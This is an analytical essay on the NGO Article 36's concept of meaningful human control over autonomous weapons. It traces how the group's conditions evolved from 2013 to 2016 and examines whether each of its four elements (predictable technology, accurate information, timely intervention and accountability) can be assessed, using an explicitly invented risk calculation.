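# Article 36's key elements of meaningful human control: what they require, who adopted them and whether they can be checked

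## What is meaningful human control, and who first asked for it?

Meaningful human control is a term from arms-control diplomacy for human control over a weapon that is substantial enough to make a use of force acceptable. The British non-governmental organisation Article 36 coined the phrase in April 2013, when it asked that every individual attack be under such control. Others have since adopted the phrase. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a United Nations conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross responded by repeating its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". There is still no settled view of what the phrase requires of a weapon or of the soldier who uses it. Article 36 left that open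 on purpose, for reasons that go back to an argument with the British government.

### The weapons, the forum and the name

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses much the same definition. Its main concern is that, because inputs from the surroundings trigger the strike, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. Some weapons that fit this definition are old. Phalanx, a gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, can fire by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic, because a person would react too slowly.

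*Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) breaks the process into steps: sensors produce data about the outside world, a computer analyses the data, and force follows, with no person in between. The machine therefore needs a target profile, which Article 36 (2019) defined as a preprogrammed set of conditions under which the weapon will apply force. Designers have to build the profile from things a sensor can detect, such as weight, the shape of a heat source, a sound or a radar return, which stand in for the intended target. A weapon meant for tanks, for example, is set to detect a heat pattern common to tanks, and it will also fire on a bus that shows the same pattern.

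Diplomats have argued about such weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which states attach protocols on particular kinds of weapon. One protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them, so campaigners saw the convention as a natural place to address these weapons too. The convention has 128 states parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The November 2026 conference gave the convention's Group of Governmental Experts two more years to develop an instrument. JURIST reports that states will decide only at the end whether it will be binding.

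The organisation Article 36 grew out of a campaign to ban cluster bombs. Richard Moyes and a colleague had worked on the campaign together, the colleague told UNA-UK, the United Nations Association in Britain, and they wanted a body free to take up any weapon that needed attention. They named the organisation after article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, according to its notice on the recruitment site CharityJob. Under the treaty text in ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that binds that state.

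Lawyers call this examination a weapon review. The Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* says the treaty sets no method or format for it. In Britain, serving military lawyers carry out the reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, which also writes the armed forces' doctrine.

### A promise and a doctrine note

On 26 March 2013 the House of Lords questioned a junior defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, about autonomous weapons. Lord West of Spithead asked whether Britain was still developing systems that react by themselves to missiles and torpedoes. Astor replied that an automatic system responds to a few stimuli in the same way each time, while a fully autonomous one would make high-level decisions from complex inputs and might not be fully predictable. He then promised, as Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013) records, that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be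 under human control".

The Ministry of Defence's own *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published two years earlier in 2011, is hard to reconcile with this. It describes a drone that watches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. If the supervisor then authorises an attack, the law treats it like an attack by a manned aircraft. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human authority. It said this would be "entirely legal" provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of armed conflict (military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality) and satisfied the rules of engagement.

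The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots*, Article 36's five-page reply to the ministry, dated 19 April 2013. Part of the reply concerns the nature of law. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and no formula determines when harm is excessive. The ministry had described this as a problem that is hard for a machine to solve. Article 36 thought this was a mistake because the rule requires a moral judgement from a person who is free to choose otherwise, which better software does not provide.

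The other part is more practical, and more of it survives in later debates. The ministry thought some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to tell apart and there is little clutter around them. Article 36 accepted that such weapons already existed, such as ship-mounted anti-missile guns and "sensor-fuzed" munitions. It observed that the case for their lawfulness depends on the operator both understanding what the sensor reacts to and controlling where and for how long it is active. The doctrine note gave no guidance on how to set the area or duration. Without such limits, Article 36 expected human control to shrink gradually, with each step resembling the one before.

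The note was a weaker target for criticism than the paper makes it look. In *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the Royal Air Force's journal, Ian Shields explains that documents of this type do not get the rigorous staffing of formally endorsed doctrine, and that some exist to give later debate a focus. The note's preface disclaims any "position of consensus". The ministry also wrote in the note that it had no intention of developing systems without human intervention in the weapon command chain. Article 36 left out this sentence while quoting twice from the same paragraph, though it did quote Astor saying nearly the same thing. The Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the note and replaced it.

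Still, there was a gap, largely because of definitions. The Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a machine that understands higher-level intent, matches a human's grasp of a situation and would "in effect, be self-aware". It called anything that follows programmed rules, however complicated, "automated". A drone that searches a district and fires on whatever fits its target profile would count as automated, so a pledge to build no autonomous weapons would not cover it.

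The promise of human control had a similar gap. Astor had said that naval personnel would always set the parameters of ships' automatic defences. In June 2013 a Foreign Office minister, Alistair Burt, repeated the promise in the Commons. Pressed on how existing automatic weapons differed from those people feared, he answered, according to Hansard (2013), that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". Article 36 had dealt with this in April. Nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters, so if setting them is enough for control, the promise excludes almost nothing. Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to close this gap.

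Article 36 also argued that if a new weapon needs human involvement to pass review, the reviewing lawyers must have some definition of that involvement. Without one, it is hard to see how they can do the review. The ministry did not publish its reviews, so outsiders could not tell whether the lawyers had a definition.

Talk of "human control" over weapons predates Article 36's paper. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which four academics founded in 2009, convened an experts' workshop in Berlin in October 2010. The workshop's Berlin Statement, which appears below ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), warns of "the loss of human control" over the use of lethal force and the conduct of war. It declares it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force, and requires that at least one human being be personally responsible and legally accountable for each such decision.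 A majority of participants voted for it, but some did not endorse it. Article 36's staff belonged to ICRAC, so the two documents are closely connected. Article 36's paper added that control must be of a certain quality, set three conditions for it, and applied it to the individual attack, the unit of action on which the law of armed conflict requires commanders to make their judgements.

### Two premises and an open adjective

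Article 36 explained the reasoning behind the phrase most fully three years later, in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper that Moyes wrote for a CCW meeting of experts in April 2016. The paper starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The first premise implies that there must be some human control, and the second implies that this control must be substantial. Article 36 uses the word "meaningful" for that threshold.

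Few governments would dispute the first premise in public. The second is more demanding, because it rejects the common assurance that a human is "in the loop". Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* quotes a November 2014 answer in which the British government said that in its operations a human assesses every target and a human authorises every release of weapons. That could describe careful judgement or someone merely pressing a button, depending on what the assessment involves. The two premises do not settle which, because they only mark the ends of a range, and any real weapon with a human operator falls somewhere between them.

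Critics said the word "meaningful" was too vague to build a rule on. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, was favorable to the idea of meaningful human control but still called the word inherently subjective. People also disagree about "control". Some take it to mean that an operator watches the system and makes every critical decision, while others think good design and reliable functioning can be enough, with no human involved in each attack. Speakers had also begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what humans were supposed to control. The British government, in UK Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2014), described meaningful human control as "an emergent concept".

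Article 36 replied that critics had misunderstood the purpose of the word "meaningful", which signals that the necessary form of control still needs defining and that states must define it. Replacing it with "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would still leave the standard undefined. The United States already had a rival wording in a 2012 Pentagon directive, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Article 36 preferred "meaningful" because it suggests human meaning, where the other words might suggest something administrative, and because "appropriate" ties the standard to context while "effective" and "sufficient" tie it to outcomes. But it did not want to fight over the choice. It also suggested that some of the criticism came from state representatives who were uneasy about a formula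 that states had not invented. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the formula is vague.

This works as a defence against the rival adjectives, since none of them has any more content, but it is less clear whether it answers the charge of vagueness. In 2013 Article 36 warned that British policy would be "so ambiguous as to be meaningless" without elaboration, and called for a "robust definition" of meaningful human control. By 2016 it was presenting the phrase as a space for discussion and negotiation.

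UNIDIR offered a better defence, pointing out that the law of armed conflict already uses terms that its treaties do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering". A treaty can therefore include a vague term, but that is little help to a reviewer who must approve or reject a particular weapon.

### When a condition can be checked

Article 36 acknowledged that its work was incomplete. It wrote that a weapon and its use would have to meet "tests of 'sufficiency'" for each element of control, but it did not supply those tests. It gave the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If the vehicles are in a reasonably bounded area that the commander knows, it may be reasonable to let a weapon strike them one by one. As the vehicles spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about what else is there, and at some point can no longer make a reasonable legal judgement about the attack. Neither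 existing law nor Article 36's list of elements fixes that point.

What is missing can be put as four marks. A condition of human control is assessable when

- somebody has named the evidence that would show whether a weapon or its user meets it,
- there is a method for obtaining that evidence,
- there is a pass mark, and
- someone has actually applied the test.

UNIDIR mentions the 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines as a precedent for limiting how long a weapon may operate. The convention requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it no longer controls it. A trial could check this by timing how long the mine stays live after that point. An example of a navy that has run such a trial would still need to be found.

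In the example of the vehicles, the commander's knowledge of the ground is harder to check. The evidence might be the age of the last surveillance image or the size of the area it covers, but Article 36 named no method for judging whether the commander knows enough and set no minimum for an attack to go ahead.

Actual use will be the hardest mark for outsiders to confirm. Military lawyers may well apply a test of human control when they review a weapon, but if they don't publish the review, nobody else can tell what the test was or which weapons failed it.

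## How did Article 36's list of conditions change from 2013 to 2016?

Article 36 published a list of conditions for meaningful human control in April 2013 and another in April 2016. The texts it issued in between contain no such list, but some of the 2016 additions first appeared in them.

### Three requirements

Article 36's April 2013 paper, written for the British government, lists three conditions. Under "information", the operator and the people who plan the attack need to know about the target area, the mission's objectives and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why any specific object "has been suggested as a target". Under "action", a human operator has to start the attack with a positive act. Under "accountability", those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

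The list sets no requirements for how the weapon itself behaves, although information about its effects would be hard to supply if it were erratic. The entry on information is also hard to apply to some weapons that the same paper discusses. It seems to be written for systems that propose a target to an operator, who can then ask why. Some munitions find a target only after launch, when no operator is there to ask why. Read literally, the condition would rule out weapons that armies already own, and Article 36 did not say whether it meant that.

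### How a sensor-fused munition works

*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36's memorandum for diplomats who met in Geneva under the CCW that November, contains no list of conditions. Article 36 instead asked states to explain how they control weapons they already have. It used "sensor-fused" munitions as the main example of what an explanation would need to cover, and named two artillery shells of this kind, SMArt 155 and BONUS.

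Shortly before firing, a commander chooses where the munition will search. The size of the search area depends on the model. There, the munition's sensors search for an object that matches the target profile, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, and the munition attacks the first match. In the November version, it homes in on the object and detonates. Article 36 changed this description in a May 2014 update to explain that the detonation creates a projectile that strikes the object. If the munition finds no match, it disables itself. After launch, the commander cannot control which object in the area the munition hits.

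People therefore control such a weapon by setting beforehand its target profile and the area and time in which it operates by itself.

Article 36 warned that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could also match the profile, but it had no test results showing that this happens. In May 2014 it added that neither the manufacturers nor the states with such weapons had published which civilian objects match the profiles, or what testing they had done to find out.

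This is the closest the early papers come to naming evidence that an assessor could use. An assessor could put a tractor, a lorry and a bus in front of the sensor and record which of them it accepts as targets. But the papers set no pass mark. Article 36 asked whether it is acceptable to deploy a weapon knowing that it will wrongly identify a certain percentage of objects as targets, but did not answer. Even a perfect score would not be enough, because the same object can be a lawful target at one time and place and a protected civilian object at another.

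Limits on area and time are meant to deal with that. Article 36 argued that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, one can expect the commander to know what else the weapon might hit, weigh the risk to civilians and, if necessary, suspend or cancel the attack. For a sensor-fused shell, the commander would presumably have to cancel before firing, since nobody can redirect it afterwards.

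### Small changes in May 2014

Much of the May 2014 paper repeats the November memorandum word for word. But in November Article 36 asked how far computer programming can "operate as a form of 'human' control", and in May it asked how far programming can "augment or enable" such control. The new wording no longer suggests that code might replace a person.

Article 36 also called information a "key factor" in control, and for the first time tied it to prediction. It said that those who plan or decide on an attack should have enough information about the weapon, and enough control over it, to predict how it will operate and what it will do in that attack. In the passage about small areas and short times, it listed "predict the weapon's effects" first among the commander's tasks. Prediction here is the commander's job, but in 2016 Article 36 also required the technology to be "predictable".

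The update's second example is Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that the Ministry of Defence had mentioned in its doctrine note as a source of useful data for autonomous operation. Brimstone's radar compares what it detects with a target signature in its memory. The missile ignores anything that does not match and keeps searching until it finds a target or destroys itself. Its users can program it to start searching only at a given point, or to accept targets only inside a designated box.

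In Afghanistan, a good profile and a small box were not enough. Article 36 cited the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which said that the rules of engagement there required a person to monitor each engagement until the missile hit. Brimstone's ability to select targets by itself did not fit this rule well, so extra mechanisms were added to let a human oversee the final choice. The reason was the complexity of that particular conflict, so the case does not show that armed forces should always demand this much.

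### Four things that reduce control

Early in 2015, Article 36 was still describing control without listing conditions. Its *Need for meaningful human control over weapons highlighted by AI experts* describes control as legal decision-making and "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings" for each attack. An assessor could check little of this, because it concerns a commander's reasoning.

A statement to the CCW's experts a few months later is more concrete. Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) reproduces what Thomas Nash told a session on the law of armed conflict on 15 April. For weapons that detect and engage targets, he said, the user has less control over the effects if the weapon

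- operates for a longer time,
- operates over a wider area,
- uses a broader target profile, or
- operates where more people and objects match that profile.

Time, area and profile come from the November 2013 memorandum. The number of nearby objects that match the profile is now a separate factor, so the same shell is assessed differently in an empty desert than on a road full of lorries.

An assessor could measure most of this in hours, square kilometres and perhaps a count of vehicles. But the factors only allow comparisons. If one use of a weapon is longer, wider, broader and more cluttered than another, the user has less control over it. Nash's statement gives no way to compare ten minutes over a crowded town with a day over open desert, and it sets no minimum level of control. He required only that an attack be contained enough for the commander to obtain and assess the information needed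 for an informed judgement.

In another session that day, Article 36 said that if "we cannot demonstrate meaningful human control" over a weapon, "we should not develop or use it". This puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon.

Article 36 also produced a fold-out chart, *Killing by machine*, for the same meeting. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) quotes the chart's explanation of the phrase: control over when, where and how people use weapons, what or whom they use them against, and the effects. This explanation closely follows the opening of the May 2014 paper, except for "what or whom". It lists what humans should control but sets no conditions for that control.

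### Two papers and a grant

The list appeared again in April 2016, in two papers for that month's CCW meeting of experts. Heather Roff, a political scientist then at Arizona State University and Oxford, wrote one with Richard Moyes of Article 36. Moyes alone wrote the other, *Key elements of meaningful human control*. According to Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons*, he drew on the joint paper for his own, which he intended as background to a talk on 12 April.

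The money came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. In January 2015 it had published an open letter on artificial intelligence, and the attached research priorities included what meaningful human control over weapons should look like. Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research, according to Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* (2015), and Roff won a grant for a joint project with Article 36. The grant record, the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, lists a recommended amount of $136,918 and Roff's affiliation as the University of Denver. By 2016 Arizona State University held the grant.

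The project also produced a database of existing and emerging weapons, which Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) describes. The researchers classified each weapon under "self-mobility", "self-direction" and "self-determination". The database does not test the four elements, because these categories grade the machine's autonomy rather than how much its user knows or can do.

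### What Article 36 added, kept and dropped

| Text | The weapon | Information | Human action | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013: three requirements | No entry | Target area, objectives, effects, reason for each target | A positive act starts the attack | For those who assess the information and carry out the attack |
| November 2013: questions to states | Target profile | What else in the area the weapon could hit | Limits on area and time | Called fundamental, with no condition |
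| May 2014: updated questions | Target profile | A "key factor", needed to predict effects | Limits on area and time | Called fundamental, with no condition |
| April 2015: four factors | Breadth of the profile | Enough for an informed judgement | Keeping the attack contained | Not among the factors |
| April 2016: four elements | Predictable, reliable, transparent | Outcome sought, technology, context of use | Timely judgement and action, potential for timely intervention | "To a certain standard", including the wider system |

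The element on technology is the clearest addition. The potential for intervention is also new to the list, though the November 2013 memorandum had already mentioned suspending or cancelling an attack. Neither 2016 paper requires that a human always be able to intervene. Article 36 wrote that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for a system that operates over a longer period, which seems to exempt a shell that searches only briefly. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, wanted some feature for timely intervention but allowed another system or process to provide it.

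In 2016 Article 36 kept its 2013 conditions on information, human action and accountability, but changed them. It extended accountability from the people behind a specific attack to those who produce and maintain the technology. The information condition became easier to meet in one respect. In 2013 the operator had to know why a specific object was a target, while in 2016 users had to know what types of object the weapon would identify as targets, whether or not the commander intended to hit them. Users of a sensor-fused shell can meet that condition if someone has tested its target profile properly. Article 36 also dropped its mention of longer-term effects.

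Neither 2016 paper mentions the 2013 list or explains why it changed. Roff and Moyes said only that they wrote a list because it was now necessary to fill in what the phrase "meaningful human control" had left open. They began with human control over technology in general and then turned to weapons, which may be why the properties of the technology come first, but they did not say so. Neither paper cites the working paper on the phrase that the Center for a New American Security in Washington had published a year earlier (CNAS 2015).

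### From "requirements" to things that "enhance" control

In April 2013 Article 36 called its conditions "requirements". In 2016 Roff and Moyes listed things by which human control "is enhanced", and offered them as working tools that were neither definitive nor exhaustive. Moyes wrote that Article 36 had "always" presented the phrase "meaningful human control" as a way to structure debate. That description fits the memoranda for diplomats from November 2013 onwards better than the paper for the British government.

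The wording also softened unevenly. In his own paper, Moyes still presented the older conditions as necessary: the commander's information is "necessary", "we need humans to apply their judgment", and the whole system "requires structures of accountability". He used weaker verbs for the added conditions, writing that control "is facilitated" where the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, and that a capacity to intervene "may be" needed.

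Article 36 required sufficiency "in all of these areas" before the overall level of control can count as sufficient, and Roff and Moyes likewise attached the word "sufficient" to each element. On that reading, strength in one element cannot offset failure in another. The word "enhance", taken alone, suggests instead that a very reliable weapon could make up for a commander who knows little about the area, as does "cumulatively", which both papers use of the elements. If each element must be sufficient, an assessor needs a pass mark for all four. Roff and Moyes conceded that these levels may be difficult to specify in detail, and they expected the decision about where to set them to be political rather than purely technical.

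## What does each of the four elements require?

The two April 2016 papers use almost the same four headings but explain them differently. Moyes worked on both, so the differences are probably not disagreements. They still matter to an assessor because some weapons would meet one version of an element and fail the other.

### Predictable, reliable and transparent technology

Article 36 defined each of the three properties in one line. Technology is predictable if people can expect it to respond in certain ways. It is reliable if it seldom fails and its design prevents failures from causing unwanted outcomes. It is transparent if "practical users can understand how it works".

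Predictability and reliability are easy to confuse. A missile whose warhead often fails to explode is unreliable, even if the manufacturer knows the failure rate. But a missile may be unpredictable even if it has worked in every trial, if nobody knows what its software responds to.

Roff and Moyes gave more detail on both. They tied predictability to production, storage and maintenance as well as design, so a weapon that was predictable when new could presumably become less so in storage. On reliability, they noted that all tools break and asked for "graceful degradation", which means that a faulty system loses abilities gradually instead of failing catastrophically. Neither paper described what this would look like in a weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC,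 gave some examples. A weapon could stop, destroy itself or return to a set area when it malfunctions or goes beyond its limits of space and time.

The papers differ most on transparency. Article 36 required that users understand the weapon. Roff and Moyes also wanted users to be able, "if necessary", to interrogate it about the "decisions, goals, subgoals or reasoning" behind its actions. An anti-vehicle mine that explodes under more than 150 kilograms easily meets Article 36's requirement, since a soldier can learn how it works in a minute, but it has no reasoning to interrogate. A weapon with a large neural network might meet only the added requirement, supplying a reason for every target while its user has no idea how it recognises one. Roff and Moyes did not say when interrogation is necessary, so simple weapons may be exempt.

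Machine learning makes it difficult for users to understand a weapon. Moyes wrote in 2019 that people may be unable to find out which features of an object trigger recognition, and that an object the software wrongly accepts as a target may look nothing like one to a human. Users then can't rely on common sense to guess what else the weapon will attack. In 2016 Article 36 had said only that unpredictable, unreliable and opaque technology is "more difficult" to control. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) is stricter, saying that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon does, using it is "tantamount to blind firing" and therefore unlawful.

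Predictable, reliable and transparent technology is not enough for control. An anti-personnel mine that explodes whenever more than ten kilograms presses on it can have all three qualities, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when.

### Accurate information for the user

The second element concerns what the user knows about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. For Article 36, the outcome includes results the commander wants to avoid. Knowledge of the technology covers the target profile and the way the weapon applies force, because a large explosive that scatters fragments endangers more bystanders than a single narrow projectile. The context includes any civilians and civilian objects nearby.

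Moyes thought that commanders did not need to know the exact sensor values in a target profile if they understood the practical consequences. That makes them depend on the people who test the weapon. His example was a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines in general. If the testers tried it only on armoured vehicles and then told the commander that it targets armoured vehicles, their report would match the trials, but the commander would not know that a civilian lorry can also set it off.

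Article 36 returns to predictability here in a different sense, writing that it is partly a characteristic of the technology, but "more fundamentally" one of the interaction between the technology and its surroundings. A munition that is predictable on a test range can be unpredictable in a town. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, similarly wrote for the US Air Force Institute of Technology that how often a searching munition attacks the wrong object depends on its sensor, its target and the terrain. He expected far fewer false attacks in a search for a missile launcher in the desert than in a search for a command van around a highway intersection.

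Roff and Moyes concluded that a weapon must come with guidance and limits on where people may use it. Such limits also have a military purpose. If a weapon can strike only once, and one tank and nine civilian vehicles match its target profile equally well, it has a one in ten chance of hitting the tank. The commander can then expect less military advantage from the attack, which makes the risk to civilians harder to justify.

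Both papers accept that this information comes from many people and machines. Article 36 required only that it come together at some point where someone can make an informed judgement. Roff and Moyes added that people's confidence in information depends on things such as how close they are to the source, whether the source was right before and whether they can verify the information. They also said that too much confidence in a system can bias people's judgement. Their list of elements includes "accurate information", but their closing summary asks for "sufficient confidence in the information". These conditions differ because a commander can be fully confident in a map that is wrong.

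### Timely judgement, action and intervention

The third element requires that a person start the attack while the information behind it is still good, and that there be some potential to intervene afterwards.

Roff and Moyes called the first part "timely human action", and Moyes called it "timely human judgement and action" in his own paper for Article 36. The addition of "judgement" matters because someone who promptly presses a button when a computer prompts them has acted in time without judging anything. But Roff and Moyes mentioned judgement in their explanation, so they probably meant much the same.

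The time limit follows from the information element, because a report that a road is empty becomes less reliable as it ages, and so does a decision based on it. Neither paper said how old the information may be. Roff and Moyes wrote that "timely" may range "from picoseconds to hours or days", depending on the technology, the context, the potential harm and the structures of accountability.

No person can intervene within a picosecond, which is a trillionth of a second, but Roff and Moyes allowed the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human". It is doubtful whether a machine's intervention can count as human control.

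There is a case for counting automatic stops, since people design them and decide when they take effect. Moyes later grouped self-destruct mechanisms and self-deactivation with an operator's ability to stop the weapon, as ways to limit how long it operates. If a commander can limit an attack by choosing a small area, a timer seems to contribute to control too.

But a timer responds only to what its designers foresaw. A timer set for ten minutes won't stop a weapon in the third minute if a school bus turns into the road. A second computer could watch for buses, but its usefulness would depend on how well it recognises them.

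Moyes examined a similar proposal in 2019, a weapon that holds its fire when it detects an ambulance. He pointed out that many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and that their markings are not always visible. The law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but such a weapon would make civilians responsible for being recognisable. It could also encourage commanders to attack places they know little about. He suggested a rule that users, when judging the risk to civilians, may not assume such a feature will work. He was less worried about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its line of fire, because the surroundings are simpler and there are fewer things to recognise.

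The ICRC's 2025 paper says weapons should let a human monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate them in time. Where that is impossible, they need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them, with self-deactivation as a backup. Such features do not by themselves fulfil the legal duty to take all feasible precautions. If a weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene and a slower one would be feasible, the law may require the slower one.

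This seems the better view. An automatic stop is a limit that a person set before the attack, so it can count towards control as a small search area does, but it doesn't let anyone respond to something new. Roff and Moyes came close to saying so. A few lines after they allowed for another system to intervene, they wrote that what matters most is that some human can act and intervene.

### Accountability to a certain standard

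Article 36 wanted accountability to cover the commander, the people who make and maintain the weapon, and those who supply information about the aims and the surroundings. This would include an intelligence officer who passes on an outdated map. Article 36 expected investigators to start with the person who activated the weapon, though they might find the fault in the technology or the information.

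Punishing a commander does nothing to control an attack that is already over, but Roff and Moyes argued that accountability also works in advance, because people who know they will face consequences adjust their behaviour to the expected standard. That is plausible, but they offered no evidence of how strong the effect is. They also said that sanctions should match both the wrongdoing and the severity of the harm. Neither paper defines the "certain standard".

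Making accountability an element of control also risks circularity. The law already holds commanders responsible for some crimes of their subordinates, but only if the commanders had "effective control" over those subordinates. Roff and Moyes wanted to apply this framework to autonomous weapons by treating the weapons as tools. They expected accountability to become simpler once states require meaningful human control, because whoever exerts the control is then responsible. Accountability therefore depends on control. If control also depends on accountability, an assessor cannot use either to establish the other, and would have to start with the remaining three elements.

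Roff and Moyes suggested developing notions such as strict liability, recklessness and dereliction of duty where existing law falls short. Roff had elsewhere compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that armed forces use to locate mines. A handler who fails to train or care for the animal properly could be held accountable for dereliction of duty. The comparison is hard to square with the idea of weapons as tools, since a dolphin does things that its handler did not choose.

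### Before, during and after use

Roff and Moyes also arranged control in three layers, which they called *ante bellum*, *in bello* and *post bellum*. The first covers design, development, acquisition and training. In the second, a commander with the finished weapon and the guidance that comes with it weighs what the weapon is likely to achieve in a particular attack against the risk of unwanted outcomes. The third is accountability afterwards.

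For the first layer they relied on "responsible innovation", the idea that researchers have a duty to prevent their work from doing harm. They cited the biologists who halted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s for fear of the consequences, but doubted that weapons engineers would do anything similar unprompted. People had not agreed on what form of human control the engineers should build in, and military and commercial secrecy limits the public debate that might settle the question.

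Some elements apply to more than one layer. Testers examine the target profile before a weapon enters service, and the commander needs their findings during the attack. Accountability comes after the attack but is supposed to influence what everyone does before and during it.

Spreading control over a weapon's whole life could let a government claim that careful design makes up for a commander who knows very little. The British minister who said in 2013 that setting the parameters is "the human element" came close to that position. Roff and Moyes stopped short of it. Their main concern was the weapon's use, which they argued nobody can fully address without also looking at design and accountability. Boulanin and colleagues were more explicit, writing that human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for control at the point of use.

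Each element needs a test of sufficiency, but neither 2016 paper sets one, and it may not be possible to set the tests separately. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) acknowledges that a weapon with a broad target profile might need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow profile. In that case, a reviewer could not set a maximum area without knowing the profile. This allows some trade-offs between elements, though each must still be sufficient.

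### Does more area or more time always mean less control?

Article 36's firmest claim in 2016 was that, for environments of equal complexity, greater area and greater time of operation "necessarily mean reduced control". A commander knows less about a larger area. Over time, people and objects come and go unpredictably, and the commander's aims may change. Article 36 accepted that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a smaller area of land.

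Other versions are weaker. Roff and Moyes wrote that a wider area and a longer time, combined with a less predictable weapon and more complex surroundings, "will likely reduce" a commander's ability to predict outcomes. Boulanin and colleagues found that greater mobility and duration "generally" increase unpredictability.

A simple sum with invented numbers helps to test the stronger claim. Suppose a weapon searches an area for military vehicles. The number of civilian vehicles that it can be expected to mistake for targets is

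p × A × (d + r × T)

where

- p is the chance that a civilian vehicle matches the target profile,
- A is the area in square kilometres,
- d is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre at the start,
- r is the number that arrive per square kilometre per hour, and
- T is the time in hours.

Let p be 0.02, d be 5 and r be 10. None of these figures comes from a real weapon or place.

| Invented case | Civilian vehicles present at some point | Expected matches |
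|---|---|---|
| 0.04 square km for one minute | about 0.2 | about 0.004 |
| 0.04 square km for six hours | 2.6 | about 0.05 |
| 25 square km for one minute | about 129 | about 2.6 |
| 25 square km for six hours | 1,625 | 32.5 |

In the smallest case, a civilian vehicle would match the profile in about one in 240 attacks. In the largest, a single attack would produce more than 32 matches. The larger area multiplies the number of matches by 625. Six hours is 360 times as long as a minute, but the longer time multiplies the number by only about 13, because vehicles already in the area at the start are counted however short the time is. How many of the matching vehicles are hit depends on the weapon. A munition with one warhead can hit only one, while a weapon that can fire repeatedly might hit many.

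The calculation includes all four factors that Article 36 (2015) says reduce a user's control. Jacques used the same product of density, error rate and area, without the arrivals, to work out how often a munition would be wasted on a false target.

As long as p, d and r are above zero and constant, more area or more time always gives a higher number, which supports Article 36's claim for environments of equal complexity. In different surroundings the order can reverse. One square kilometre of the same countryside gives 0.3 matches in an hour. In the same time, 100 square kilometres of open sea gives 0.04, if p is the same and each square kilometre has 0.01 civilian vessels at the start and 0.01 arriving per hour.

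If barriers keep all civilian vehicles out, d and r are zero, and so is the number of matches, however large the area. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where they have taken measures to exclude them. But fences decay, as Moyes noted, and the soldiers who monitor them may have to flee, so the risk can return during a long operation.

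The bigger problem is that the sum measures risk, not control. A commander who fires into a desert she knows nothing about may endanger nobody, but she has little control over what the weapon hits. A pilot who deliberately bombs a full car park has a great deal of control and destroys many civilian vehicles. The sum also doesn't account for changes in what the commander wants, such as after a ceasefire, when even a strike on a tank would be a mistake.

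With live monitoring, a longer operation is not necessarily a riskier one. Suppose an operator watches the large area for the full six hours and cancels 99 out of every 100 mistaken strikes. The 32.5 matches then lead to about 0.3 strikes on civilian vehicles. Without an operator, the same area produces about 2.6 matches in the first minute, so six supervised hours could be less dangerous than one unsupervised minute. The operator may also know more about the area at the end than at the start. A 99 per cent success rate is a generous assumption, especially over a slow link. Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response at anything from milliseconds to minutes. Still, the ICRC reports that almost all such weapons operate under real-time supervision by a human who can intervene.

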